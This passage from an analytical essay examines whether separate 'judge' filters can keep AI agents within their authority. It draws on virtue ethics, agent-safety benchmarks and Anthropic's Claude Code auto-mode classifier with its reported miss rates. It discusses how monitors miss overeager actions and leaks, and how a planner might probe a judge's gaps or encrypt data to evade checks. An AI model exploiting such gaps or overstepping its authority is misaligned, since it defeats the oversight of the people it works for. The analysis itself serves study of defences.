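In *virtue ethics*, which goes back to Aristotle, character is central, and good actions are those that a person of good character would perform. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue from this that attaching an ethics module could not make a machine moral, because moral behaviour is a property of the whole system. They compare this with the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that the brain has no dedicated circuit for morality.

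They propose building a machine in two steps. Its designers first give it the capacity to form dispositions of character, then put it in an environment where it can learn good ones. It would learn from people's reactions, from reflecting on its past actions, and from observing people who set a good example.

This objection is right that a filter can block a deletion but can't make the planner care about the person whose work would be lost. A conscientious employee clearing out temporary files might notice that one contained a colleague's unsaved work, and ask about it. A separate module is also easier to remove. Slocombe and Dennis point out that an agent whose ethics were part of all its thinking couldn't think without them, whereas an agent with a separate ethics module would keep working if someone disabled the module.

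However, a company can want compliance without expecting virtue from the component that enforces it. Banks hire honest cashiers and still require a second signature for large payments. If the company built character into the whole agent, it would still have to establish that the entire trained system had the right character, which is probably harder than testing a judge with two possible outputs.

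Present agents need some outside help. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which eight language models with no added safeguards attempted 648 tasks, four times each. An attempt counted as a clean success if the agent finished the task and made none of the tool calls listed as violations. The average rate of clean success per task was 33.7%. In some of the other attempts, the agent didn't overstep its authority but failed to finish the task. Still, 86% of the tasks had at least one clean success, which suggests that a filter would usually leave a way to finish the job.

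*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares a separate judge with an agent that receives the policy and regulates itself. The judge learned from examples generated in 698 scenarios, each pairing a proposed tool call with the rules, the context and evidence of what the call did. In tests on 254 other scenarios, the judge reduced the attack success rate by 40–44% relative to the self-regulating agent and rejected fewer harmless requests, but more than half of the successful attacks remained. The self-regulating agent was an ordinary agent that had read a policy, not one trained for good character, so the comparison doesn't refute Berberich and Diepold. A company could also use both methods, as Neufeld did, whose trained Pac-Man agent performed best with a supervisor.

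### How much a judge has to understand

A judge needs only the concepts in its rules, not the understanding of the situation that Premise 1 requires. To apply Rule 2, it needs to know the time, the agent's identity and whether a command alters files. Knowing why space is short, which files matter most and how long compression will take helps a planner, but the judge doesn't need this information.

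This reply works well when each concept is easy to apply. The retention setting is a harder case because the judge has to know that another program will delete the records as a result. So even a short list of concepts can require a lot of understanding, especially if the rules cover everything an action causes.

Premise 2 compares this understanding with planning, and the comparison depends on the task. Suppose the storage agent has to arrange 20 maintenance jobs, and certain jobs must not run immediately after certain others. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the planner may have to search through a great many to find one that works. The judge only has to check 19 pairs of neighbouring jobs in a proposed order.

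Judging an action can also be harder than taking it. Suppose the company forbids its agents to send customers' names to outsiders. An agent can encrypt a list of names in a second and attach it to an email. Without the key, the judge can't determine whether the attachment contains customers' names. Arbitrary scripts are even harder to judge, because no program can determine for every script whether it will ever break the rules.

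The company can often avoid such hard cases by changing the rule. If agents may not send attachments that the judge can't read, checking becomes easy again, though this also blocks some harmless encrypted files. Premise 2 is therefore false for many rule sets, and a company has some control over whether it is true of its own rules.

### Whether the judge needs as much assurance

A judge counts as an agent only in the broad sense used in this field, which also covers thermostats, so the label alone isn't alarming. A judge can do less harm than a planner because it can only permit or block the commands it receives, whereas a planner can compose any command. Work stops if the judge blocks everything. If it permits everything, the company is roughly where it would be without a judge, except that its staff may have stopped paying attention.

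The judge also isn't rewarded for deleting the customer records, so it has no incentive to leave gaps in the rules open. A planner that earns points for free space does have an incentive to search for them. Engineers can test the judge repeatedly on the same cases and count its errors. Moving the problem from the planner to the judge may therefore make it easier to solve, which the argument's conclusion does not account for.

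This reply has limits. The planner can still search for the judge's mistakes, and a judge built on a language model may have learned unintended tendencies. The two components may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes 100 forbidden actions and the judge misses 10% of forbidden actions in general. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the planner's, about 10 will run. But if both components are copies of one language model and neither classifies the salesperson's spreadsheet as a customer record, all 100 could run.

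### Language models as judges

Language models now classify actions as permissible or impermissible in widely used software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve commands and changes to files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. In "auto mode", a language model makes these decisions instead.

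Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, run without a verdict from the judge. Edits inside the user's project folder also run without one, because the user can review them later. The judge checks everything else, including shell commands, against more than twenty default rules, which forbid actions such as disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action.

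The judge works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a human.

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the judge into a bad verdict, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the judge performed worse on cases where agents had exceeded their authority. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. This counts against a broad reading of premise 1. The judge needed evidence of what the user had authorised,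 but more information about the situation could make it less accurate.

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

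The reasoning stage makes the judge far less annoying but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the agent overwrites the project's shared history, and the judge accepts the request as permission, although the user didn't mention overwriting anything. The storage agent's judge could make the same mistake if the administrator wrote that the old records "can go".

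Human judges did much worse in a later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task, during which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the language model refused 89%. The model refused 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers refused six that the model allowed, and both allowed 110. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

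The testers weren't protecting their own work, so careful owners would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the experiment shows that asking a human offers little protection when that person has to answer dozens of routine questions.

Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into real programming sessions. When Anthropic then gave the judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This supports a narrower version of premise 1, in which a judge needs the particular facts that make an action forbidden. For example, sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private to the team, but it is a leak if the repository is public.

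Another outside evaluation provides less evidence about the judge. None of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions succeeded against agents in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without the judge, so most of that result was due to the agents themselves.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, and an independent test produced a less favourable result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in 128 deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios. This isn't an estimate of the everyday miss rate, because ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary ones. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the judge, because edits inside the project folder run without a check. Jilk's warning applies to these edits, since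 even a perfect judge would have missed them.

### Dividing the judge's work

Judges have more trouble with complete policies than with lists of dangerous actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several methods of judging whether agents followed company policy on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The methods' weighted agreement with human labels was between 0.595 and 0.672, below the 0.688 that a program would have scored by always answering "compliant". The best language model's score fell to 0.460 when it received the policy document.

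The fall may partly reflect the labels. The annotators agreed only after they narrowed the question to outcomes, so a judge that read the policy could have counted breaches of procedure that the labels ignored. Even with the narrower question, the annotators' raw agreement was only 0.65 to 0.74. Wittgenstein's point about practice applies here, because a judge can't reliably match a practice if the people who define it disagree. The task was also harder than judging one proposed command, because it included working out what the agent should have done instead.

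*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each clause of a policy into a separate condition that a program can check against individual events. ShieldAgent, a system described in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), already does something similar by translating written rules into networks of simpler probabilistic checks. The 2025 paper also presents its own judge, PolicyGuard-4B, and reports that this small model detects policy violations with high accuracy. Its accuracy at that size is evidence against premise 2, at least for the policies tested.

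Rule 1 divides fairly naturally into four questions.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Will the command remove or overwrite data? | Run it on a copy of the server |
| Does the data include customer records? | Use a classifier, and ask a person about doubtful files |
| Does the register contain an approval for this deletion? | Look it up |
| Did the data officer issue the approval? | Check a digital signature |

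Each part is simpler than the whole, as Dennett required, and engineers can test each one separately. Errors still add up. If four independent answers are each correct 98% of the time, all four are correct only about 92% of the time.

The division also leaves most of the understanding to one component. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, identifies this problem in a proposal to extract a "moral module" from artificial organisms that have evolved in a simulation. The module could respond only to the simulated world, so it would need a translator to describe real situations to it. Gudmunsen warns that the translator's interpretations could bias the module's verdicts.

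For the storage agent, the translator is the classifier that recognises customer records. It has a much narrower job than the planner, but the other three checks can't correct its mistakes. If it labels the salesperson's spreadsheet as an ordinary document, the filter will permit the deletion without looking for an approval.
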